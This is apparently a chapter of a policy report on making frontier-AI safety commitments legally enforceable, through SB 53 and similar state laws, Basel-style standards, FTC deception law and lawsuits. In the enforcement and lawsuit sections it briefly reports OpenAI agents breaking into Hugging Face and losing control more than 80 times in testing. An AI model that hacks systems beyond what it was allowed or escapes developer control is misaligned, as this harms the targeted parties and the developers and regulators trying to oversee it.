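The simplest method is to copy the standard's wording, as the EU did with the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list. Legislators can then see exactly what they are enacting, but they can also weaken the text before they pass it. The copy also goes out of date when the standard changes.

American federal agencies often refer to a published standard instead of copying its text, but they must name a specific edition. If the publisher issues a new edition, the old one remains the law until the agency adopts the new one. An AI testing protocol fixed in this way could be useless within two years.

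A law can also adopt whatever version of a standard is current. Some British shipping regulations do this, so an amendment agreed at the International Maritime Organization can take effect in Britain without new legislation. This would suit AI, but it lets an outside body change domestic law. Legislators would want to know who controls that body, especially if AI companies sit on its committees.

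Finally, a legislature can require each firm to write, publish and follow its own rules. California did this for website privacy policies in a 2003 law, and its AI law works mainly the same way.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) treats several countries adopting the same standards as a form of "regulatory interoperability". One benefit is that international companies find it harder to shop around for convenient rules. But the paper also notes that repeating existing rules entrenches them, which is a problem if the rules are poor.

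Copying commitments into statute can also protect companies. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced that February and separate from the law Illinois later passed, would shield developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, or agree to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements.

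### The Basel accords

Central banks from the leading economies set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision at the end of 1974, after the German bank Herstatt collapsed and left foreign banks with unpaid currency trades. Its members are central banks and bank supervisors. Under its charter, its decisions have no legal force.

In 1988 the Basel Committee agreed its first accord, under which banks would need capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. Capital is mostly shareholders' money, and it absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. The risk weights were zero for loans to rich countries' governments, 50% for mortgages and 100% for loans to companies.

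Take a bank with $100 million in US government bonds, $200 million in mortgages and $400 million in company loans. Its risk-weighted assets are:

(100 × 0) + (200 × 0.5) + (400 × 1) = $500 million

If the bank has $35 million of capital, its ratio is 35 ÷ 500, or 7%, which is too low. It could either add $5 million of capital or cut its company loans by $62.5 million, because 35 ÷ 437.5 is 8%.

The accord attached no penalty to a capital ratio of 7%, but American law does. Since the early 1990s, Congress has required regulators to step in when a bank's capital falls below set levels. A bank at 7% must submit a plan to restore its capital, and regulators restrict its growth in the meantime. If its capital nearly runs out, they normally close it.

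The threat of exclusion from major markets helped bring about the accord itself. In January 1987 American and British regulators agreed on a joint capital standard, and foreign banks feared they would have to meet it to operate in New York and London. Japan and the other committee members agreed on a common text within a year. More than 100 countries eventually adopted the accord, though most had no seat on the committee.

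Patricia Jackson and colleagues found in a 1999 review for the committee that the average capital ratio at large banks in the member countries rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. Investors were also demanding stronger banks, so the rise can't all be credited to the accord. Banks also learned to exploit the risk weights. A loan to a very safe company needed as much capital as a loan to a risky one, so banks had a reason to sell the safe loans and keep the risky ones.

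### Checking the copies

In 2012 the Basel Committee began to assess whether members' domestic rules matched Basel III, the version of its standard that it had agreed after the 2008 financial crisis. Assessors from other members compare the rules with the standard, clause by clause, and give one of four grades, from compliant to non-compliant.

In December 2014 the Basel Committee graded the EU "materially non-compliant" with its bank capital standard, the second-lowest grade, and gave the United States the second-highest. Most of the EU's rules matched the standard, but the EU did not require banks to hold capital against some of the risk in derivatives contracts with governments, pension funds and ordinary companies. It also let them hold less capital against loans to small businesses.

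The grades carry no penalty, but some governments have cared about them. China, Switzerland and Brazil corrected parts of their rules while the assessors were still at work. The EU, however, kept both the derivatives exemption and the small-business discount when it revised its banking law a decade later. European businesses wanted the exceptions, and no other government was willing to shut European banks out of its market over them.

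Countries have been slower to adopt the final part of Basel III. The committee agreed on it in December 2017, and members were supposed to apply it from January 2023, after a delay for the pandemic. The EU applied most of it in January 2025 but has twice postponed the rules on trading risk, now to January 2027. Britain also postponed its start to 2027. American regulators published a proposal in July 2023 that would have raised capital requirements for the largest banks by about 16%. The banks fought it, including with television advertisements during football games, and the United States still had no final rule at the start of 2026. European and British officials cited the American delay as a reason for their own.

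AI companies reason the same way when they make their safeguards depend on what rivals do. A common standard should solve that problem, but each domestic legislature has to enact it separately and can wait for the others to act first.

### From Seoul to California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Much of the statute, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), reads like a legal version of the Seoul commitments published by the UK government.

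| Subject | Promise in Seoul | Duty of a large developer under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish one by the Paris summit | Publish one, follow it and review it every year |
| Thresholds | Set limits beyond which a severe risk is intolerable | Describe how the company defines and assesses its thresholds |
| Stopping | Don't develop or deploy a model if safeguards can't keep the risk below the limit | No direct duty; describe how the company reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company |
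| Outside assessors | Explain how they are involved, "if at all" | Explain this in the framework and again for each new model |
| Changes | Announce them and give reasons | Publish important changes, with a justification, within 30 days |
| Telling the government | Share sensitive details "as appropriate" | Send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use, normally every three months |

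SB 53 has no equivalent of the hardest Seoul promise, which is not to develop or deploy a model if its risks can't be kept below the company's thresholds. But the law requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so a company that writes the promise into its framework is legally bound to keep it until it changes the framework.

SB 53 also goes beyond the Seoul commitments. Developers must report critical safety incidents, and they may not retaliate against safety staff who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. A large developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about whether it is following its framework, unless it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

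The first item on the list of what a framework must cover is the developer's approach to "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The developer doesn't have to adopt any particular standard, so it might comply by writing that it monitors new standards and adopts those it finds useful. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page describes another weak connection to international texts. Every year the department must compare the law's definitions with widely accepted standards, but it can only recommend changes.

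The statute's rules on incidents come closer to real incorporation. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least as strict as the state's own reporting rules. A developer that then chooses to follow the federal text breaks California law if it fails to comply. Non-binding federal guidance could therefore become enforceable in California. The legislature could use the same device for an international text, such as the common evaluation framework promised in Paris, once that text is written.

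### Three states, one template

New York and Illinois adopted laws close to California's. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before and after signing it that December. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), California's wording replaced much of the text. Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois passed SB 315 that summer, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) described it as the third law built on the same core template.

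The details below come from the statutes, including New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds |
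| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework; report on each new model; summarise internal-use risks; protect whistleblowers | As in California, but without the whistleblower rules; also register with the state and help pay for the regulator | As in California; also register and help pay for the regulator |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
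| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and only large developers are liable for them. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but it faces no fine under these laws if it doesn't.

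The Illinois audit is the biggest addition. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has substantially complied, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The audit would show whether a company follows its framework, which outsiders have mostly had to guess, but not whether the framework is good enough.

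New York also placed its new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, and gave the office power to write rules. The office could therefore make the duties more precise without new legislation. It can also consider requiring further disclosures, such as what a company did after an incident.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea hosted the Seoul summit and passed its AI Basic Act seven months later, in December 2024. The act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of models above a computing threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each model's life, and to set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. The government's decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the American state laws. Large foreign companies with many Korean users must appoint a representative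 in the country.

The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A fine that small would barely affect a frontier developer. An official order to fix a problem might matter more, because ignoring it would put the developer in open conflict with the government of a valuable market.

The summit probably added urgency to a law that South Korea was going to pass anyway, although the dates make the act look like a product of the summit. Korean legislators had already been debating AI bills for several years, and the act covers much more than frontier safety, including support for the domestic industry and labels on AI-generated content.

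### Where the laws came from

The American laws draw even less on international commitments than their wording suggests. In SB 53, California's legislature says that major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough. New York's legislature gives nearly the same explanation, and neither explanation mentions the Seoul commitments.

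The timing also suggests that SB 53 grew out of domestic politics. In February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a tougher bill that would have made developers write a safety protocol and follow it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and commissioned an expert report. Wiener then wrote SB 53, which adopts key parts of that report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The threshold of 10^26 operations came from a 2023 executive order by President Biden.

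CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares six state bills with the Seoul commitments, the EU's Code of Practice and a proposal by Anthropic. It finds that all of them share a core of a published framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation. CSIS attributes this to "coevolution", in which the same companies, researchers and campaigners worked on several texts at once. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported California's SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's code. Coevolution seems a better explanation than the idea that the Seoul commitments led to California's legislation.

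Seoul may still have helped. Several large companies published their first frameworks just before the Paris deadline, so by 2025 legislators could describe frameworks as normal practice and ask companies to do little that was new. The same logic limited what they could pass. An earlier version of SB 53, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed them. CSIS reports that New York also dropped compulsory outside checks after fierce opposition, and that none of the newer bills it studied in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan kept SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut their models down completely. (Developers later promised shutdown mechanisms voluntarily in Paris.)

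Companies were less hostile by the time Illinois acted. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported its bill, including its audit provisions, according to the Daily Herald. Two similar laws already existed, so a third with the same definitions added little work.

### The first year of enforcement

SB 53 apparently did not cover the first serious incident to test it, in which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The law defines a "critical safety incident" mostly as death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, which it sets at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The definition also includes a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially increases the risk of such harm. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Wiener considers the narrower law a mistake. The EU's definition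 is wider and includes serious cybersecurity breaches.

Disputes over frameworks have also begun. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. OpenAI was interpreting its own rule, as Google had done in the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, but this time the attorney general could ask a court to reject the company's interpretation.

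In September, the group made a simpler complaint that OpenAI had not published risk assessments, including on loss of control, for its new Astra models, despite having committed to do so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Anyone can check whether a document exists, so this kind of breach should be the easiest to prove.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has concentrated on the break-in. He announced a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the department is monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. On 15 November Bonta sued, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced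 models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Claims like these can rest on older consumer protection law as well as SB 53, so the case may not settle what the new statute requires.

The public can't yet tell how many incidents companies have reported, because the reports are confidential. The Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing anonymised totals in 2027. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law matters for the rest of the country and abroad, which is plausible given how closely two other states have copied it.

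### Does the law reward weak frameworks?

A company that must obey its own framework has a good reason to promise less. The attorney general can sue a company for skipping a test it promised to run before every release, but a promise to "take appropriate measures" is almost impossible to break. Lawyers had little reason to read safety frameworks closely before, but they will now want to edit them.

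METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve published frameworks, but not in those of Amazon or xAI. A law that requires each company to follow its own framework therefore places the strictest requirements on the companies that volunteered the most.

Anthropic has shown how a company can limit its legal exposure. In December 2025 it published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later it removed its unconditional promise to pause from the voluntary policy. SB 53 did nothing to prevent this change, though it can't be blamed for it. Even if the promise had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the revised framework with a justification.

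Bank supervisors had the same problem. The second Basel accord, agreed in 2004, let large banks calculate their risk weights with their own models. In 2013 the Basel Committee asked banks to assess the same hypothetical loans, and found that differences between their models could move a 10% capital ratio up or down by as much as two percentage points. Banks also had an incentive to use models that gave low risk weights. The final Basel III rules still allow banks to use their own models, but the resulting figure for risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard formula gives. If the formula gives $500 million and the bank's model gives $300 million, the bank must use $362.5 million. At 8%, it then needs $29 million of capital instead of $24 million.

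A floor for AI would let companies design their own frameworks but require some things of all of them, such as outside tests, before release, of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. The state laws set no such floor. They list ten subjects that a framework must cover and leave the substance to the company. The EU's code comes closer, at least for the companies that signed it.

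The objection is right about incentives, but voluntary frameworks were already vague and easy to rewrite before SB 53. The law at least makes it risky for a company to publish an impressive framework and ignore it. Its worst effect would be to persuade legislators that the problem is solved before they have set minimum standards, which are much harder to agree on than a duty to publish.

### Congress and the fight over state law

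Congress can override, or pre-empt, state law. A federal law can set a minimum and let states go further, or it can replace state rules altogether. A law that replaces state rules would suit companies that want one set of rules, and it could leave them with fewer duties than they have now.

In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to block most state AI regulation for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with laws he considered onerous. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so SB 53 stayed in force.

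In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act followed in July, proposing uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). House committees approved eleven AI bills that summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

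Anthropic then circulated its own draft, which Politico published in October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are today. The Next Web reported that the draft would also override some state laws, and that Anthropic promised to rewrite that part.

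By early December the debate had changed considerably. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, organise evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It relies on independent organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
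- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent organisations, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and officials could limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities.

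The SAFE AI Act would set the minimum standard that the state laws lack. It has one Republican backer, and the other two bills have none. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, and at the current pace developers would release several generations of models in that time. Democrats will control Congress from January, but President Trump opposed federal AI legislation as recently as September and could veto any of these bills.

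The White House is pressing companies to carry out their September promises. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A statute would survive a change of mind in the White House better than this deadline or the September pact would.

A federal regulator would also make international standards easier to enforce, because it could both negotiate them and apply them at home, as national bank supervisors do through the Basel Committee. California can fine OpenAI, but it can't represent the United States in talks with China.

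### The four questions for frontier AI

The state laws set some precise duties, such as publishing a framework or reporting an incident within 72 hours. The duty to follow the framework is only as precise as the company makes it. Bank capital rules are more precise, but AI has no equivalent of their 8% ratio because experts don't agree on how to measure the risk.

Outsiders can already see whether a company has published its documents, and the Illinois audits should reveal more from 2028. Whistleblowers and subpoenas can expose what happens inside a company. But none of the three laws gives officials a routine right to test a model or inspect a developer, whereas bank supervisors can examine a bank's books whenever they want. The narrow definition of an incident also keeps early warnings out of the reporting system.

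*Can someone impose a cost that the offender cannot avoid?* American developers can't easily escape these laws, since most have staff or offices in California and all want customers in New York. But they can afford the fines. A company with annual sales of $20 billion earns $1 million in about 26 minutes, while the EU's maximum fine for the same company would be 3% of annual sales, or $600 million. Fines for several violations would add up, and a public trial could do more damage than the fine. Chinese developers are much harder to reach, so binding them would take Chinese law.

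California has shown that it is willing to take a leading developer to court, and its attorney general can do so without the consent of other states or countries. Legislators have been more cautious. Those in two states dropped audit requirements when companies objected, and California depends heavily on taxes from the technology industry. States' willingness to act will also matter little if Congress replaces their laws with a weaker federal one, though that looked less likely by December 2026 than it had in June.

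## Company promises enforced by regulators and courts

American regulators could punish a company for breaking a published promise long before California passed SB 53. Consumer protection law covers companies that tell the public one thing and do another, even if the claim was voluntary. A voluntary AI commitment can become enforceable without a new statute if the company repeats it to its customers.

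### When a broken promise counts as deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A 1983 FTC policy statement sets out what the agency must show to prove deception.

1. The company said, left out or did something likely to mislead people. Breaking a promise can qualify.
2. It would mislead a consumer who was acting reasonably. The FTC considers the overall impression, so a qualification in small print may not save the company.
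3. The claim was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what people bought or did. The FTC presumes that express claims are material.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that any customer lost money. Under Chairman Andrew Ferguson, it has already applied this law to claims about AI. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, although the tool was only 53% accurate in tests.

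The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence, so it negotiates an order that typically lasts twenty years. If the company then breaks the order, a court can impose a penalty of more than $50,000 per violation.

A 2005 EU directive deals directly with codes of conduct. Under it, a company misleads consumers if it advertises that it is bound by a code and then breaks a commitment that is firm and verifiable rather than aspirational. The companies' promise in Seoul to publish a framework before the Paris summit was firm enough to meet that test, but most of what they promised to put in the framework was not.

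### Safe Harbor and the Google order

The closest precedent for enforcing voluntary international promises this way is Safe Harbor, which the EU and the United States agreed to in 2000. European law restricted transfers of personal data to countries with weak privacy protection, including the United States. An American company could still receive the data if it publicly declared that it followed seven privacy principles, such as telling people how it would use their information. No company had to join, but the FTC could treat a false declaration as deception.

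In February 2010 Google launched Buzz, a social network inside Gmail, and some users found that it had revealed the people they emailed most. The FTC alleged that Google had broken its own privacy policy and misrepresented its compliance with Safe Harbor by using Gmail data for a new purpose without giving users proper notice or choice. Google settled in 2011 under an order that barred it from misrepresenting its privacy practices or its compliance with any privacy programme, and required independent audits every two years for 20 years.

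The FTC soon accused Google of breaking the order. Google had told users of Apple's Safari browser that the default settings would block its advertising cookies, then got around those settings. The FTC also alleged that Google had misrepresented its compliance with an advertising industry code. In 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million, about four hours of its revenue that year. Penalties for breaking an order can be far larger. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, for breaking a 2012 FTC order.

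Overall, Safe Harbor was rarely enforced. A 2008 study by the consultancy Galexia found 206 companies that falsely claimed to be members, and the FTC didn't bring its first case until 2009. By late 2013, when more than 3,000 companies belonged, it had brought ten.

The EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 and its successor, Privacy Shield, in 2020. In the first ruling, the judges accepted self-certification in principle but said its reliability depended on effective ways to detect and punish breaches. That supports the complaint about weak enforcement, but in both cases the judges were mostly concerned that American intelligence agencies could access the data and that Europeans had no proper remedy against them. The FTC's power to police companies like Google did not extend to the National Security Agency. An AI company's promise about how its models will be used has the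 same weakness if the company's own government can override it.

### Testing one sentence from a safety framework

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a firmer promise than most about models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic lists its protections, including filters that block dangerous exchanges and are at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers". Anthropic says the details may change, but "we will maintain equally or more robust measures over time".

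Suppose, for example, that Anthropic switched off the filters on a cheap version of its model to save computing power but left that sentence on its website.

The policy's wording is precise enough for this case because it names a baseline, and having no filter is clearly worse than having the first one. If Anthropic had replaced the filter with a different kind of safeguard, experts could argue for years about whether it was equally robust. A goal from Anthropic's safety roadmap would be even harder to enforce, because the company describes those goals as "not hard commitments".

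Anthropic also calls the policy a "living document", and it issued five versions between February and July 2026. It could therefore drop the promise and then remove the filters without deceiving anyone, as long as it announced the change. But the power to amend would not excuse having the filters off while the promise was still public. Privacy law restricts amendments a little more. In 2004 the FTC objected when the education company Gateway Learning loosened its privacy policy and applied the new terms to information it had already collected. Safety promises have no obvious equivalent of previously collected data, so the precedent probably wouldn't help much.

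Readers can also misunderstand how firm a policy is. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by the employee who led the 2026 rewrite, acknowledges that people easily got the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. Under the FTC's test, that impression could matter even if the policy's text always allowed changes.

Materiality is the hardest step. The FTC wouldn't need to find a customer who had relied on the sentence, but the promise should be one that could affect a purchase. People who use Claude to write emails gain little personally from a filter against bioweapons, and it sometimes gets in their way. A hospital or bank might care about its supplier's safety record, so the presumption that express claims are material could be enough. Anthropic also has a public web page on how it is meeting its voluntary commitments,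 last updated in July 2026. That makes it easier to argue that the company presents its pledges to customers as well as governments.

The people at greatest risk have never bought anything from Anthropic. Their injury would fit better under the FTC's separate power over unfair practices, which covers substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits elsewhere. An unfairness claim would not require a broken promise. A deception claim would be strong if the company had plainly removed a safeguard while still advertising it, but it would fail for most of the loosely worded promises in the published frameworks.

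### Investors, government buyers and accident victims

Other areas of law can give the same promise legal weight, but each protects a different group.

| Route | Who can sue | How the promise matters |
|---|---|---|
| Securities law | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | A false claim about safety practices may mislead investors |
| Government contract | The buyer, sometimes through a whistleblower | The contract can turn the promise into a condition of payment |
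| Negligence | People harmed by the developer | The promise is evidence of what a careful developer does |

In October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the document a company files before first selling shares to the American public. Investors can sue over a material falsehood in such a filing without proving that the company knew it was false. Congress also excluded first share offerings from the protection it gives companies' forecasts. If an S-1 wrongly stated that the weapons filters were running, investors who lost money would have an easier case than the FTC.

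Companies can protect themselves by warning investors about the dangers of their technology. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) and Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) report that Anthropic warned investors in its SEC filing that its technology could threaten humanity's existence. A company that discloses a risk can still be penalized if it describes the risk as hypothetical after it has happened. Facebook paid the SEC $100 million in 2019 for telling investors that outsiders might misuse people's data when it knew that a researcher already had.

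Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to bear costs for safety. Securities law does not favour safer companies, though, and would also penalise a developer for hiding from investors a plan to sacrifice profits for safety. Courts also often treat general ethical statements as aspirations, as a federal appeals court did in 2017 with Hewlett-Packard's code of conduct, which its chief executive had broken.

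A government buyer can avoid arguments over whether a company's framework is only aspirational by writing it into a contract, much as the World Bank puts its own policies into loan agreements. A contractor that knowingly hides a breach and still bills the US government may owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. A whistleblower who brings a successful case gets a share of the money. In 2022 the rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a former employee's allegation that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity, and he received $2.61 million. A contract clause covering a company's AI framework would give engineers a similarly strong reason to report skipped tests. But an agency would first have to want such a clause, and in its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon was trying to remove a supplier's restrictions.

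A government can also demand promises in exchange for permission. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). A regulator can get substantial commitments from a company that urgently needs its approval, but such chances are rare.

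In a negligence case, the victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. The Seoul commitments could help the victim because a developer that skipped a test would struggle to argue that the test was unreasonable after twenty companies had promised to run it. Courts also often admit a company's own rules as evidence, but many won't treat breaking them as negligence in itself, partly because that would punish companies for setting themselves high standards.

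An industry's low standards are not a complete defence either. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand still held these owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. Pledges make that argument easier, since companies that have publicly agreed on a precaution can't claim it was unknown.

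### The California lawsuits against OpenAI

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, several plaintiffs filed suits that test how far existing law applies. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, filed the first suit over the break-in on 29 September 2026 in San Francisco. LASST is suing in its own name, not on behalf of a class, and wants an injunction to prevent future hacks rather than damages.

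California's Unfair Competition Law lets plaintiffs base a claim on the breach of another law. LASST chose the state's computer crime statute, which covers anyone who "knowingly" gets into a computer system without permission. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST also relies on a state AI law, in force since January, that bars developers from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

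The AI law removes one defence, but LASST must still show that OpenAI acted knowingly. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST accuses employees or officers of actual knowledge or "willful blindness". Its best evidence may be the timing, since the complaint alleges that OpenAI took a compromised internal tool offline on 5 July and restarted the tests two days later, and that the attack on Hugging Face began within days. That might show recklessness more easily than knowledge. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, recounts that the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that hacking laws are poorly suited to autonomous agents because those laws depend on a person's intent.

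LASST must also show that it was itself injured. It says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing officials and the public about the incident instead of doing other work. A 2023 ruling supports this argument. California's Supreme Court accepted this kind of lost staff time as an injury when an association of doctors sued the insurer Aetna. Hugging Face would be a more natural plaintiff, but it hasn't sued. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

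Public Citizen and three other groups filed a much broader complaint in November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes at length the companies' own warnings about catastrophe. In one, from its amended S-1, Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI disaster.

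Bonta's November suit comes closest to enforcing what a company has told the public. He accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of misleading users and the public about its testing (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that faces "every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). That argument would be risky in a negligence case, because *T.J. Hooper* held that a company can be negligent even when it follows common industry practice.

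Bonta wants an injunction, any profits from the alleged misconduct and $2,500 per violation. A court can count each misleading communication as a separate violation, which is how California won $302 million from Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of surgical mesh. All three cases against OpenAI are at an early stage, so none has yet established whether a safety promise is enforceable.

Other states are suing OpenAI over its chatbot. Florida's attorney general sued in June for deceptive practices, negligence and other wrongs, and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In September he asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. A group of state attorneys general brought another consumer protection case in October.

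### Washington's change of attitude

The Trump administration still prefers existing law to new AI legislation, but it has become much more willing to use that law. In 2024 Ferguson, then a commissioner, opposed an FTC order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that could generate fake reviews. The FTC cancelled the order in 2025 under his leadership. By September 2026 he was arguing that companies are responsible for what their agents do. Zweifel-Keegan thinks the FTC can enforce the White House commitments that developers made that month.

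One day after the White House signing, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating AI companies (Ruberry 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). Two weeks later it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each. *Scoop* (Curi 2026) reports that the FTC asked about safety incidents and safeguards and requested marketing materials, which it would need for a deception case. The FTC plans to make executives testify.

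The same law can serve different aims. Earlier in 2026, the FTC proposed a policy stating that developers may be deceiving consumers if they alter a model's answers to comply with AI laws in Colorado and other states, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) objected that the policy would make the government the judge of truth. President Trump removed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in 2025, so the agency's priorities are likely to follow the White House's.

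### Would companies promise less?

Deception law gives companies the same reason as SB 53 to promise less. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic justified loosening its policy by pointing to other developers, so the change is not clear evidence of that legal pressure. Companies might also become less frank about AI's dangers because campaigners are now quoting their warnings in court.

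A legislature can require companies to make a promise, as California did, but companies can still keep it vague. Safe Harbor handled this better because governments wrote its seven principles, so the companies that publicly agreed to follow them could not weaken the text. Companies joined because membership gave them an easy way to receive data from Europe.

Governments could make the evaluation framework they promised in Paris enforceable in the same way, once it is written. A developer would declare that it follows the framework, and the FTC or a state could sue if the declaration was false. Developers would still need a reason to make the declaration, and lighter EU scrutiny or access to government contracts might be enough.

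### The four questions for frontier AI

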